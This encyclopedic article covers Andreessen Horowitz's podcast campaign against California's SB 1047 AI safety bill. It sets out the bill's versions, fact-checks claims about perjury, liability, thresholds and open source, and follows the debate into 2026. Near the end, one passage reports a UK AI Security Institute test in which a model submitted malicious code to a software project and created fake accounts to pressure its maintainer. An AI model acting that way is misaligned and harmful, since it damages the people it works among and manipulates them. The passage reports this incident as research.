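# Andreessen Horowitz's podcasts on California's SB 1047 and state AI bills

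## The bill and the firm's podcasts

In 2024 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) used its podcasts to campaign against SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of the largest artificial intelligence (AI) models. The bill's author, State Senator Scott Wiener of San Francisco, disputed the accuracy of what the firm told its listeners. The firm defended its statements in a letter that August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September. People from the firm continued to argue about state AI laws on its podcasts in 2025 and 2026.

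Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 on 7 February 2024. In *Senator Wiener Introduces Legislation to Ensure Safe Development of Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence*, his office promised safety standards for developers of the most powerful systems but not for startups with "less potent models". Much of the later dispute was about whether the bill's text matched that promise.

### Which models the bill covered

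The bill sorted models mainly by the amount of arithmetic used to train them. The usual unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, which is one addition, multiplication or similar step on numbers stored in a form much like scientific notation. SB 1047 set its threshold at 10^26 operations over a whole training run. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), the analysis for a hearing on 18 June, the most advanced models of the day had used roughly a tenth of that total. The bill used speed only to define a computing cluster, a group of linked machines with a capacity of at least 10^20 operations per second. A cluster running at exactly that rate would take a million seconds, about eleven and a half days, to reach 10^26 operations.

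A model above the threshold was a "covered model". By early June 2024 the definition also required that the computing power used to train the model cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices when training began. Salaries and money raised from investors did not count towards that sum.

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on new data, which adjusts its weights, the numerical parameters that determine how inputs become outputs. In the bill, a "derivative" was a copy of a covered model, whether unchanged, modified or combined with other software. Under the June text, the original developer had to guard against harm from both the model and its derivatives. That responsibility passed to someone else only if they fine-tuned the model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, which made the result a covered model in its own right.

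The committee's analysts doubted that an original developer could guarantee so much. OpenAI had told customers that a model's behavior begins to change after 50 to 100 examples, which the analysts put at about 200,000 tokens (the word fragments a language model reads). A leaked specification put the original training of OpenAI's GPT-4 at 13 trillion tokens, 65 million times as many. Someone could therefore change a model's behavior with a tiny fraction of the computing power that would shift responsibility for it away from the original developer. The committee's remedy was to let a regulator reset the computing thresholds from 2027.

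This mattered most for open-source models, which on the podcasts means models whose trained weights anyone can download, run and modify. Once other people have the weights, the developer has no practical way to supervise how they use them or to recall the copies.

### What developers had to do

The Assembly passed the final text of the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (California Legislature, 2024) on 28 August, and the Senate agreed to it the next day. Before training a covered model, a developer had to protect it against theft and tampering, build the ability to carry out a "full shutdown", and write a safety and security protocol. The protocol had to set out the developer's safeguards, how it would test whether the model posed an unreasonable risk, how it would account for later modifications, and when it would shut the model down. The developer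 then had to put senior staff in charge of the protocol, review it every year and publish a redacted copy, and the attorney general could ask for the unredacted version.

The bill addressed the risk of "critical harm", which included mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It also included mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, or from a model that acted with little oversight and did something that would be a serious enough crime if a person did it. Other harms of comparable gravity also counted. The bill excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

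Before release, the developer had to assess whether the model could cause such harm, keep test records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests, and take reasonable care to put safeguards in place. If an unreasonable risk remained, the developer could not release the model. After release, the developer had to provide a yearly statement of compliance, signed by the chief technology officer or someone more senior, and report safety incidents within 72 hours. Yearly independent audits would have begun on 1 January 2026. The bill also protected whistleblowers and made operators of large computing clusters check who their biggest customers were.

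The attorney general would enforce the bill. The main civil penalty could reach 10 percent of the model's computing cost for a first violation and 30 percent for a later one, or about $10 million and $30 million for a model just over the $100 million line. That penalty applied only if a violation had caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or had created an imminent threat to public safety. The attorney general could seek an injunction without showing any of these. Employees who suffered retaliation could go to court themselves.

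The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection called the June requirements "not onerous", partly because the large developers claimed to meet most of them already, but the law firm Orrick (2024), writing in July, expected "substantial compliance obligations" for companies that train the most powerful models. Both can be true, since a company that can spend $100 million on one training run can also afford substantial compliance work.

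### How the text changed

LegiScan's *Bill Texts* lists twelve versions of SB 1047 between February and September 2024, so the accuracy of a statement about the bill can depend on its date. Wiener's original was the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024). By 16 April the bill had a slightly different title, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), and a looser procedure. Senators amended it again on 30 April and 16 May and passed it on 21 May by 32 votes to 1. The bill as passed kept the April safety standard, which Digital Policy Alert's *Passed Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* quotes. The largest rewrite came in the Assembly in June.

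| | Introduced, 7 February | Senate stage, text of 16 April (Senate vote 21 May, after two more amendments) | Committee amendments, 18 June (new print 20 June) | Final text, 28–29 August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Training threshold** | More than 10^26 operations in 2024, or similar performance or general capability; no cost test | More than 10^26 operations, or enough computing power to expect the performance of a 2024 model of that size; no cost test | More than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million in computing cost | Same as June |
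| **Fine-tuning threshold** | None; a fine-tuned copy was a derivative | None; a fine-tuned copy was a derivative | At least 3 × 10^25 operations; no cost test | At least 3 × 10^25 operations and more than $10 million |
| **Safety standard** | "Reasonably exclude the possibility" of a hazardous capability, or else follow a protocol that gives "reasonable assurance" | Same test, now for an optional "limited duty exemption" | "Reasonable assurance" against an unreasonable risk of critical harm; not "full certainty or practical certainty" | "Reasonable care" to avoid an unreasonable risk of critical harm |
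| **Penalty for false statements** | Perjury | Perjury | Perjury | No perjury clause; a ban on misleading statements about the protocol that violate state law |
| **Full shutdown** | The model, all copies and all derivatives on any device in a person's custody, control or possession | Same as February | Training; "a covered model"; derivatives that the developer controls | Training; covered models and derivatives that the developer controls |
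| **Oversight body** | Frontier Model Division in the Department of Technology | Same as February | Five-member Board of Frontier Models, with the Division under it, in the Government Operations Agency | Nine-member Board of Frontier Models in the same agency; no Division |
| **Who could sue, and when** | Attorney general, for a civil penalty | Attorney general, for a civil penalty | Attorney general, with reasonable cause; damages or a shutdown order only after harm or on an imminent risk to public safety | Attorney general, for any violation; main civil penalty only after harm or theft, or on an imminent risk to public safety |

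On the early text, JD Supra, a legal news site, described the attorney general's power to enforce it as exclusive.

The 5 June version of the bill came out the day before the firm's first episode on it. That version already had the $100 million test and the definition of reasonable assurance. It treated a fine-tuned model as a derivative unless the fine-tuning had used more than 25 percent of the original computing power. It also narrowed the shutdown duty to machines in the possession of the original developer or a cluster operator, with an exception for models obtained under a standard license without negotiation. The exception seems meant for open-source releases, though the California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill, found it hard to interpret.

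The Chamber also objected to the limited duty exemption. A developer had to decide whether a model was safe enough to qualify before training it, but could hardly know without training it. The Chamber called this a catch-22 that would stop companies from training frontier models. This was an overstatement, because under the April text a developer without the exemption could still train a model if it first met the bill's safety duties. But the procedure was confusing, and the committee saw little sense in exempting some of the largest models from the rules entirely, so it removed the exemption in June.

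The June definition of a full shutdown also left a gap by attaching the phrase "controlled by a developer" to derivatives but not to the covered model itself. The committee's analysts nonetheless read the duty as covering only models that developers themselves control. They assured open-source users that downloaded models would contain no "immutable kill switch", explaining that a developer could build the shutdown capability into the hardware. The August text closed the gap by applying the wording about control to both the covered model and its derivatives.

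The August change to the safety standard brought the bill closer to ordinary negligence law. Californians are already responsible for injuries they cause through "want of ordinary care or skill", a rule the California Senate Judiciary Committee set out in its analysis of the bill. Under the final text, a court judging a developer's care would consider the quality of its protocol, how faithfully the company had followed it, and how the protocol compared with those of similar developers, but none of these factors would be conclusive. The August fine-tuning clause was less neatly drafted. Read literally, it excluded copies fine-tuned for less than $10 million from the main definition of a derivative, unless they fell under another part of it.

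The bill reached Newsom on 9 September, and BillSponsor's *California Senate Bill 1047* dates the veto to 29 September.

### The shows, the speakers and the firm's money

The firm's flagship program, the a16z Podcast (now The a16z Show), carried the first episode on the bill on 6 June 2024. In that episode, *California’s Senate Bill 1047*, Midha and Harris (2024) attacked the bill as a threat to startups and open-source AI. Anjney Midha was a general partner, one of the senior investors who decide where the firm's money goes, and Derrick Harris was the firm's venture editor. The episode notes included a call for listeners to read the bill and "spread the word".

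Ben Horowitz and Marc Andreessen, who founded the firm, host The Ben & Marc Show. The AI + a16z podcast is for AI engineers, founders and investors, and the a16z AI Policy Brief covers legislation. Martin Casado, another general partner, leads the firm's investing in computing infrastructure. He gave his fullest 2024 interview on SB 1047 on a show that an a16z colleague co-hosted. The later episodes on state laws feature Matt Perault, the firm's head of AI policy, and Collin McCune, its head of government affairs. Jai Ramaswamy, the chief legal officer, signed the letter to Wiener.

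That letter, which a16z (2024) sent on 2 August, also gives the plainest account of what the firm had at stake. The firm reported over $35 billion in committed capital, the money that investors have pledged to its funds. It wrote that those funds held investments in nearly 100 companies developing AI, and it described itself as a leading investor in startups and open-source developers. It also wrote that several of its companies had raised well over $100 million to train their models. A few of them might have crossed the bill's threshold themselves, and others depended on models from developers who would. The firm therefore had good reason both to study the bill closely and to dislike it, but neither motive shows whether it read the text correctly.

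Under a disclaimer on the website that carries the podcasts, views in posts, including podcasts, belong to the individuals quoted and not to a16z Capital Management, the firm's investment adviser. Formally, then, Midha's comments on SB 1047 were his own opinion. But when Wiener objected to warnings that startups and their founders would face civil and in some cases criminal liability, Ramaswamy defended them in his letter as concerns that a16z itself had "expressed publicly".

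## The June 2024 episode and the dispute over liability

a16z released its episode on SB 1047 on 6 June 2024, sixteen days after the Senate vote. On 19 June it published an edited transcript, Midha's *What You Need to Know About SB 1047* (2024), in which the interviewer appears only as "a16z". The 5 June version of the bill was current on both dates, since the next print came out on 20 June.

### Midha's case against the bill

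Midha described founders and investors as "blindsided", but the bill's author, Wiener, had published a detailed outline in September 2023, five months before introducing it, as he recalled in his letter of 1 July, *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* (Wiener, 2024).

Midha's main objection was that the bill regulated models instead of the people who misuse them. He compared AI models to databases, describing them as neutral tools. He said they might let attackers work faster and on a larger scale but left unchanged their methods, such as spear phishing (fraudulent messages tailored to one victim), deepfakes and misinformation. He said less about the harms the bill was aimed at, which were mass casualties and damage of $500 million or more. He thought it "highly unlikely" that models would go rogue and produce weapons of mass destruction, and he dismissed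 the safety concerns as largely "science fiction".

He also predicted that the bill would favor large technology companies, whose lawyers and lobbyists could shape its definitions. He warned that most startups would have to move to other states or countries.

He proposed "zero liability at the model layer" instead. Lawmakers would punish malicious users, pay for defensive AI systems for the military and law enforcement, and speed up open-source development with American allies. He asked listeners to read the bill, call their Assembly members to urge a no vote in August, and post about it on Twitter, where he believed legislators were paying attention.

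### Proof of safety

Midha said the bill "requires developers to prove that their models can't possibly be used" for hazardous purposes, which he called an impossible standard. The 5 June text required much less. A developer could claim the limited duty exemption by giving "reasonable assurance" that its model had no hazardous capability and would not come close to having one. Under the text, reasonable assurance did not mean "full certainty or practical certainty". A developer who wrongly claimed the exemption in good faith could correct the error by reporting it within 30 days of finishing training and taking the model out of operation until it met the other rules. Without the exemption, a developer could still train a model under a safety protocol and release it unless an "unreasonable risk" remained.

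Midha's wording probably comes from an earlier draft. The California Legislature's February text required a developer to "reasonably exclude the possibility" of a hazardous capability, and the April version kept the phrase. Midha's "can't possibly" paraphrases it but omits "reasonably." It was still a poor paraphrase, because the older drafts also let a developer proceed under a protocol without excluding anything.

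The timing only partly excuses the claim. *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, a clause-by-clause review by the blogger thezvi, shows that the 5 June revision introduced the new standard together with the $100 million cost test. The interviewer asked Midha about the cost test, so both of them knew of the revision. The firm then left the claim in the transcript it published two weeks later. In its introduction, the firm also wrote that developers would have to certify before training that their models had no hazardous capabilities, which presented an optional exemption as a general duty. A CalMatters transcript shows that Wiener had agreed at a hearing the day before to drop the exemption.

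Midha had reason to worry about how a developer could satisfy the test, because it covered capabilities that would appear only after outside experts had modified the model, and those are hard to rule out. *California's Proposed AI Safety Law Puts Developers at Risk* argued that the bill's security rules posed a similar problem, because leading researchers disagree about how to protect models against the risks the bill named.

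a16z was not alone in overstating the standard. The R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter on California bill SB-1047* objected that developers would have to "guarantee" against misuse. Brookings' 2024 commentary *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* lists the claim that the bill demands proof among four main misrepresentations. *Lies and deception*, an article by Lovely and the journalist Shakeel Hashim, calls Midha's version "simply not true".

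The firm did not defend it. In a16z's *Senate Bill 1047* (2024), the 2 August reply to Wiener, Ramaswamy quoted the definition of reasonable assurance and complained that it gave no guidance on what the term meant short of certainty. This objection was different from the earlier one and better. Brookings also considers reasonable assurance less well established in law than reasonable care, which replaced it later in August.

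### Perjury and the threat of jail

The interviewer told Midha that the bill would "impose civil and in some cases criminal liability on model developers". Midha accepted this description and called it misguided to impose such liability "when downstream users do something bad". He said that no rational founder would "risk jail time" to advance AI.

According to the California Legislature's summary, breaking the bill's safety rules carried a civil penalty. Developers could face criminal liability because they had to sign certain statements to the state under penalty of perjury. The interviewer's claim was therefore accurate but incomplete. Midha's claim was inaccurate because a customer's crime could not turn a developer's honest statement into perjury.

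Brookings explains that to convict someone of perjury in California, a prosecutor must show that the person willfully stated something was true while knowing it was false. Wiener made the same point to the firm, saying that a good-faith mistake or a wrong prediction about a model is not perjury. Y Combinator, which funds and trains startups, claimed in a letter also signed by about 140 AI startups that developers "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software", as quoted in Silicon Republic's *Y Combinator rallies start-ups against California’s AI safety bill*. Wiener called that claim "categorically false", his harshest criticism, and called a16z's "misleading".

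Wiener had copied the line from the transcript exactly. In its reply, a16z put quotation marks around a different version, in which the liability fell "on startups and their founders". Wiener had complained in part that the original line suggested the bill covered startups, and a16z's rewording made that claim explicit.

The firm accepted that perjury requires purposeful conduct, but it objected that executives would have to swear to forecasts. A senior officer had to describe the harms that a model might reasonably cause and assess the risk that the safety protocol would fail to prevent them. The firm expected officers to fear prosecution for leaving out some remote disaster. Their lawyers would tell them to list every danger they could think of, and the state would learn very little from the lists. Ramaswamy cited accounting research in which financial analysts made worse decisions once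 companies disclosed more than a certain amount.

This is plausible as a prediction about cautious lawyers, though it exaggerates the legal danger. An officer who sincerely thinks a disaster too unlikely to mention is not lying, though one who conceals a bad test result may be. *California's Proposed AI Safety Law Puts Developers at Risk* shared the firm's concern but suggested a practical defense, taking expert advice to show there was no intent to lie. Brookings adds that prosecutors rarely bring perjury charges and even more rarely win them. The state did allow for the possibility, however. From the New World's *Block SB 1047*, an article against the bill, quotes a Senate committee's estimate of "hundreds of thousands of dollars" in extra county jail costs.

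The firm also objected that, to its knowledge, no government had required software developers to swear to a product's risks before selling it. Under the June committee amendments, however, a developer could file the first certification up to 30 days after releasing a model. The August amendments removed the perjury clause.

### Liability for other people's misuse

Midha said the bill held developers responsible for "any misuse" of their models, even by someone who had modified them. He compared this to holding carmakers responsible for "every accident" that drivers cause after altering their cars.

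He would have had a strong case against the May text. Under that version, Brookings notes, one company could alter another's model indefinitely without taking over any liability for it. *Thoughts on SB 1047* criticized the same gap. The 5 June revision narrowed the gap. The developer of a model trained with 10^26 operations was no longer responsible for any version that someone else had fine-tuned with more than 2.5 × 10^25 operations. Below that threshold, the original developer still had to take reasonable steps to stop others from turning the model into something catastrophic.

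This duty was a real burden, and the Assembly committee's analysts doubted that developers could meet it. But it only required precautions against a short list of extreme harms. A similar car law would require the makers of the most powerful cars to guard against modifications that could kill large numbers of people, without making them pay for every crash.

Wiener replied that developers already faced broader liability under tort law, which lets people sue whoever wrongfully injured them. He said any victim could sue over a model of any size, with or without SB 1047. If he was right, Midha's "zero liability at the model layer" would have gone well beyond defeating the bill by taking away claims that Californians already had.

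Wiener then understated his bill's reach, writing that the attorney general could sue "if and only if" a developer neglected its safety duties and a catastrophe followed. Goldman (2024) reported this without comment in the Fortune article *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate*. But the June text also allowed the state to act on an imminent risk to public safety. According to Brookings, the attorney general could at that stage sue over negligent safety practices before any harm occurred. In *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, a summary from one of the bill's sponsoring organizations, Calvin presents the restriction of civil penalties to cases of harm or imminent risk as new in August.

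The firm also disputed Wiener's account of tort law. It argued that contracts govern most software use and that California courts defer to those contracts by barring negligence claims for "pure economic loss." That rule would matter to a business customer who lost money, but it would do little to block claims by people injured in an attack, who have no contract with the developer and have lost more than money.

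The firm was right that SB 1047 created new obligations. Even strict product liability applies only once a company sells or distributes a product, whereas the bill imposed duties before training began, including on developers who never sold their models. Developers would have had to pay for audits when the field had no standard measures of AI safety. The firm also feared that competitors could use public records requests to obtain confidential reports.

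It described the penalties as "massive". For a model that took $100 million of computing to train, the maximum penalty was $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Those amounts were 2 and 6 percent of the $500 million damage threshold for a critical harm, and private lawsuits after such a disaster could cost far more. But the maximum penalties rose with the cost of computing, to $100 million and $300 million for a model that took $1 billion. Courts could also disregard a corporate structure that a developer had set up to escape liability. An order to shut down or delete a model would have the widest effects of any remedy, because startups that had built products on the model would lose access through no fault of their own.

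Midha expected developers to avoid the bill by leaving California. Wiener answered that it applied to anyone doing business in the state, wherever they had their headquarters. The firm countered that the text contained no such rule and that courts presume state laws don't apply outside the state. The June definitions of "developer" and "person" did not mention location, so Wiener was describing how he expected courts to read the bill. The firm's complaint that the bill would burden commerce across the country is in tension with its complaint that a company could avoid the bill by moving.

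### The training threshold and the Macintosh

The interviewer described the bill's threshold as 10^26 operations "per second". Midha correctly described it as the total number of operations used to train a model and compared it to the amount of steel that goes into a car. The interviewer then claimed that the Macintosh G4, an Apple desktop computer of the 1990s, would have counted as a national security threat under "this bill's parameters". Midha called this "a great historical example".

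A G4 could perform about 10^9 operations a second. At that rate, it would need 10^17 seconds, or roughly 3 billion years, to reach 10^26 operations. Even an iPhone 14, which a16z says can perform 15.8 trillion operations a second, would need about 200,000 years.

The comparison comes from export controls. In the 1990s the United States required licenses to sell fast computers to certain countries, measuring speed in millions of theoretical operations per second. The G4, which Apple launched in 1999, exceeded the limit for some destinations, and Apple advertised it as a supercomputer. The G4 is a fair example of the problem with fixed speed limits, which ordinary computers soon exceed. The firm repeated the comparison in its August letter, writing that the old rules would apply to today's smartphones. SB 1047, however, set no limit on computer speed, so buying a faster computer would not have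 brought its owner under the bill.

Midha's more serious argument was that the threshold would "quickly expand to cover many more models", because better algorithms let developers match an older model with less computing power. That followed from the Senate's version of the bill, which also covered models that performed as well as a 2024 model trained with 10^26 operations. The 5 June revision deleted that clause, so a developer who reached the same performance with fewer operations could fall outside the bill.

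Cheaper computing also raised the effective threshold. At a price of $1 for every 10^18 operations, a run of 10^26 costs $100 million. If the price halves, a developer must use twice as many operations to meet the $100 million cost test. In June 2024 thezvi cited a rough estimate of $70 million for 10^26 operations, which would already have put the effective threshold at about 1.4 × 10^26. thezvi, who supported the bill, complained that it would now grow weaker over time, while Midha was warning that it would grow stronger.

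Midha considered the cost test as flawed as the operation count because he thought nobody had settled whether it included salaries, data or human feedback. The bill's text had largely settled this by counting only the cost of computing power. His question about earlier training runs was harder to answer, because the definition did not say whether a failed first attempt counted towards the model that followed.

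### Whether startups were covered

Wiener told the firm flatly that the bill did not apply to startups, but it contained no exemption for them. A young company that spent more than $100 million on computing for one model would have had to comply. a16z wrote that early-stage AI startups "routinely" exceeded that figure, but it cited as evidence the money they had raised from investors, which also pays for staff, offices and more than one model. Yacine Jernite of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing open-source models, told Goldman that public bodies and coalitions of researchers, as well as companies, train models that the bill might affect.

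The firm also argued that the bill would affect startups that fine-tuned existing models. It correctly pointed out that the June text set no minimum cost for a fine-tuned model, which counted as a new covered model if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 operations. At $1 per 10^18 operations, that much fine-tuning would cost $30 million, which is less than Wiener's $100 million threshold but still more than most small companies could afford.

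Ramaswamy then misapplied this figure. He listed three existing models above it (Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, Meta's Llama 3.1-405B and probably GPT-4) and predicted that the number of models under the law would at least triple within a year. His source, the research group Epoch AI, was counting the operations used to train those models from scratch. The clause concerned fine-tuning a model that the bill already covered, and according to Wiener no publicly released model had yet reached 10^26 operations, so the count should have started at zero. The firm also cited Epoch AI's estimate that training computation was growing 4.1-fold a year. At that rate the leading companies would probably soon pass 10^26, but a small developer would still have had to spend more than $100 million to join them.

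Its broadest claim was that anyone who modified a covered model "in any way" would be subject to the law. This confused the models the bill covered with the developers it regulated. A lightly modified copy was still covered as a derivative, but the duties fell on whoever had done the initial training or enough fine-tuning. The 5 June text explicitly excluded "an application developer using sourced models". Brookings also concluded that the firm had misread the definition of a developer.

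a16z had a better argument about future changes to the thresholds. The firm objected that the bill placed "no requirements or guardrails" on the Frontier Model Division's power to reset the computing thresholds from 2027. The bill did require the Division to follow scientific evidence and recognized standards and to focus on the riskiest models, and it did not let the Division change the $100 million test. But that test did not protect companies that fine-tuned other people's models, so a lower fine-tuning threshold could have reached much smaller businesses. The August amendments fixed this by adding a $10 million minimum, which, as Calvin notes, no agency could change.

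## Open source, model size and Newsom's veto, July to December 2024

Martin Casado gave his fullest interview on SB 1047 to The Aarthi and Sriram Show, which Aarthi Ramamurthy and Sriram Krishnan host. The show was not an a16z podcast, but Krishnan worked at the firm and introduced Casado as "my partner and friend". They recorded the episode, *SB 1047 passes the CA house*, about a week before the Assembly voted on 28 August 2024, and Krishnan wrote its introduction minutes after the result. He told listeners that he disliked the bill, but he put its supporters' arguments to Casado and sometimes pressed him on them.

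The founders' own program offers much less on the bill. On 16 July, Ben Horowitz and Marc Andreessen endorsed Donald Trump for president on The Ben & Marc Show. Fortune (2024) quoted Andreessen's warning that President Biden's executive order on AI would create "an OPEC of AI". The episode's chapter list has an entry for the order but none for SB 1047 (The Ben & Marc Show, 2024). The notes to a November episode, *New AI Policy Update on Safety, Censorship & Unexpected Risks*, do not mention the bill either.

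### Casado's case

Casado described the bill more accurately than Midha had in June. He said a company whose training run cost over $100 million would report to the state on its safety measures and would face some liability if it neglected best practices and a catastrophe followed. He wrongly said a state body would audit the models; the bill gave that job to independent auditors. He preferred to discuss the bill's spirit because its text changed "almost daily". He later called Wiener a "rogue politician" who had ignored experts and founders, but many of the changes Casado had complained about were responses to critics.

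Casado mainly wanted lawmakers to identify a marginal risk, meaning a danger beyond what existing software already makes possible, before writing new rules. He argued that the internet had brought new dangers. The Morris worm, a program that copied itself from machine to machine, had disabled computers, and a country that relied on networks became more vulnerable than an enemy that did not. Casado saw nothing comparable after four or five years of large AI models. He cited Dawn Song, a Berkeley computer scientist who takes AI safety seriously and had advised Dan Hendrycks, one of the people behind the bill. According to Casado, Song considered marginal risk an open research question and thought it was too early for policy.

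He wanted to fund that research and apply existing software law. If the research came too slowly, he would regulate particular uses, such as deepfakes and child sexual abuse material. California was already working on such rules. *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* (Wiener, 2024), written to Representative Zoe Lofgren on 11 August, listed nine other AI bills on matters such as deepfakes, election advertising and automated decisions. Wiener added that some of the technology companies fighting SB 1047 also opposed some or all of those bills.

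An unknown risk can still be real, and the bill's safety tests and incident reports would have produced some of the evidence Casado wanted. He replied that a rule written before the risks are understood may target the wrong thing. His main example was the bill's focus on large models.

Casado was less persuasive about the bill's supporters. He dismissed Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most eminent AI researchers, as Canadian academics who had no experience of technology policy and would not have to live with the consequences. Where they lived did not affect whether they were right. He was also inconsistent, because he counted Yann LeCun, who did not live in California either, among the accountable opponents on the grounds that his employer, Meta, was Californian.

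### Whether the shutdown rule banned open release

Opponents claimed that the shutdown rule would make open release impossible and that legal risk would deter companies from attempting it. Casado made the legal-risk argument. Y Combinator had warned of a "de facto ban", and the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li said the rule would kill open-source AI. Andreessen Horowitz argued from the bill's text in its August letter, writing that the rule applied to every covered model, "whether in the control of the developer or not".

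The June text partly supported the firm, because it mentioned control only for derivatives. Read alone, the phrase "a covered model" would require a company to stop copies that strangers had downloaded, which was impossible. But Brookings points out that the bill counted unmodified copies as derivatives, so a downloaded copy fell under the clause that mentioned control, and the company did not have to stop it. This reading fits the whole definition better, although a company facing a penalty of $10 million or more would not want to depend on it.

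Wiener said the bill was clearer than it was. In his July letter, he wrote that an amendment had made the exemption for open models "crystal clear", and on 11 August he again told Lofgren that the bill was clear. Later that month, legislators added the missing words about control, which made the ban argument plainly wrong. The Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) described the rule as applying to models that companies "directly control".

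a16z had two further objections to the rule. Developers had to build the shutdown capability before training, and the firm argued that they could not know in advance whether a model would be covered, so every model would need a kill switch. This is unconvincing for the June text, because a company plans and pays for its computing and is unlikely to spend $100 million on a training run by surprise. The firm also compared kill switches to backdoors in encryption, which hackers can exploit. That would be a serious flaw in a switch built into the model itself. A company that runs a model on its own servers can simply stop the servers, though an attacker who reached those controls could still cut off its customers.

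### Whether legal risk would deter open release

Casado argued that Meta might stop releasing its models because it spent more than $100 million on training runs and could not tell what the bill made it liable for. Startups and academics would then lose the models they build on. He said Meta had already withheld models in the European Union because of similar legislation.

The European comparison is weak because neither example in the firm's letter isolates the effect of liability for catastrophic harm. For the first, the letter cited one article about a single multimodal Meta model, which handles images or sound as well as text. The second, Apple, concerned the Digital Markets Act, a European competition law.

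Brookings accepts that the bill would have made open release harder if a jury found that releasing a dangerous model without restrictions fell short of reasonable care. A jury could find this because people can strip the safeguards from leading open models in 45 minutes for less than $2.50. But Brookings adds that the bill would have made a difference only to the extent that tort law did not already require similar care. Nathan Calvin, who helped shape the bill, said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that companies wrongly generalize from a few statutes that shield them, when the common law has no exemption for harm done by a computer.

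This defense understates what the bill added, because the bill's ban on releasing a model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm would have applied before any injury occurred. The ban would also have affected open developers more than closed ones, because a company cannot withdraw model weights once it has published them.

The bill restricted only models that might help cause mass casualties or comparable disasters, and Casado believed that no model added to those dangers. If he was right, Meta should have found it easy to show reasonable care. He could still object to the cost of testing and to uncertainty about how a court would judge the tests, but these are much smaller threats to open source than the one he described.

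The firm had a stronger case when it said the bill gave open-source developers little in return. Wiener pointed to an advisory committee and a seat on the board for someone from the open-source community. Neither reduced a developer's duties, and a16z noted that the tax credits the committee might consider would need a separate bill. It also feared that courts would treat the committee's nonbinding guidelines as evidence of what was reasonable.

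### Model size and danger

Casado said there was not "a shred of evidence" linking safety to the amount of computing used in training. He said he could probably train a very dangerous model with $1 million and classified data, and could train a harmless one with $100 million. He thought large general models were safer in one respect, because they average over their training data and so cannot invent new weapons. Vijay Pande, a partner at a16z and a Stanford professor, had examined a supposedly novel AI-designed neurotoxin and found that all its components were already highly toxic. Casado worried more about small systems trained for one purpose on sensitive data, like AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins.

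His examples prove that a size threshold will miss some dangerous models and include some harmless ones, but danger could still rise with size on average. Wiener's defense of the threshold was also more modest than the view Casado attacked. Wiener wrote that 10^26 operations excluded models that testing had found incapable of critical harm. Models above the threshold had to undergo tests, which a harmless model could pass.

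Casado also said that the industry, including small companies, had caught up with the 10^26 figure in Biden's executive order "within a year and a half". The order was only ten months old, and Wiener had said in July that no publicly released model had reached that figure.

Later results contradict the claim that averaging prevents general models from doing anything new. In *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (October 2026), Anthropic reported that an internal model had found, with no human input, the core of an algorithm that refuted a central assumption of computer science. A closer test comes from biology, where OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (November 2026) describes general-purpose models designing proteins that showed evidence of binding to five targets in the laboratory. Casado was right to take specialized models seriously, since they helped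 supply sequences and choose candidates in that work, but he was wrong to treat general models as a safe alternative.

### Cyberattacks and biology since 2024

Wiener told Lofgren that the bill was meant to prevent "very tangible" harms such as new pathogens and attacks on power grids, not scenarios from *The Terminator*. He quoted an expert who had tested a model's knowledge of biological weapons and found that such tools had gone from "absolute crap" to "quite good" in a year. Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT, expected models to be able to create novel pathogens soon. These warnings about the near future were informed, but they did not measure how much a model added to what an attacker could already do.

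The best direct measurement supports Casado's view. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., February 2026) reports a randomized trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from AI models made no significant difference to whether they completed a core set of tasks, though the models were about a year newer than the ones Casado was discussing. But the trial did not test experts or later models. Anthropic's *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5* (September 2026) treats that model, as a precaution, as reaching the company's lower risk threshold, which concerns help with known kinds of chemical and biological weapons. In November Anthropic judged that a newer model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not crossed the higher threshold for novel weapons, so Esvelt's forecast had not come true by that measure.

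Cyberattacks fit Casado's account less well. CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (November 2026) reports a warning from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre of a marked rise in attacks since September. The agency found that the methods were familiar but the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent. Casado had asked for "new types of threats", and by that test he was still right, but an old attack that becomes cheap enough to repeat thousands of times is also a marginal risk. Some attackers used cheap open models, which supports his point that danger is not confined to the most advanced systems, though such models may have been expensive to train.

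Some newer AI behavior has no close parallel in ordinary software. In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026), the UK AI Security Institute described a test in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute had switched off the model's cyber safeguards and reported that no harm resulted. Before these cases, Casado had still called marginal risk an open research question on a16z's podcast, in *How Should AI Be Regulated?* (January 2026). The evidence on biology was compatible with that view, but by the end of the year the evidence on cyberattacks made it much less plausible.

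### Whether progress was levelling off

Krishnan asked Casado about *Situational Awareness*, an essay by the former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner. Aschenbrenner had plotted the improvement from one GPT model to the next and asked why it should stop. Casado replied that computer systems tend to follow a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that climbs steeply and then flattens. He said that growth in processor speeds, memory and data rates had looked unstoppable at first, and that AI models were running short of data and "do seem to be slowing down".

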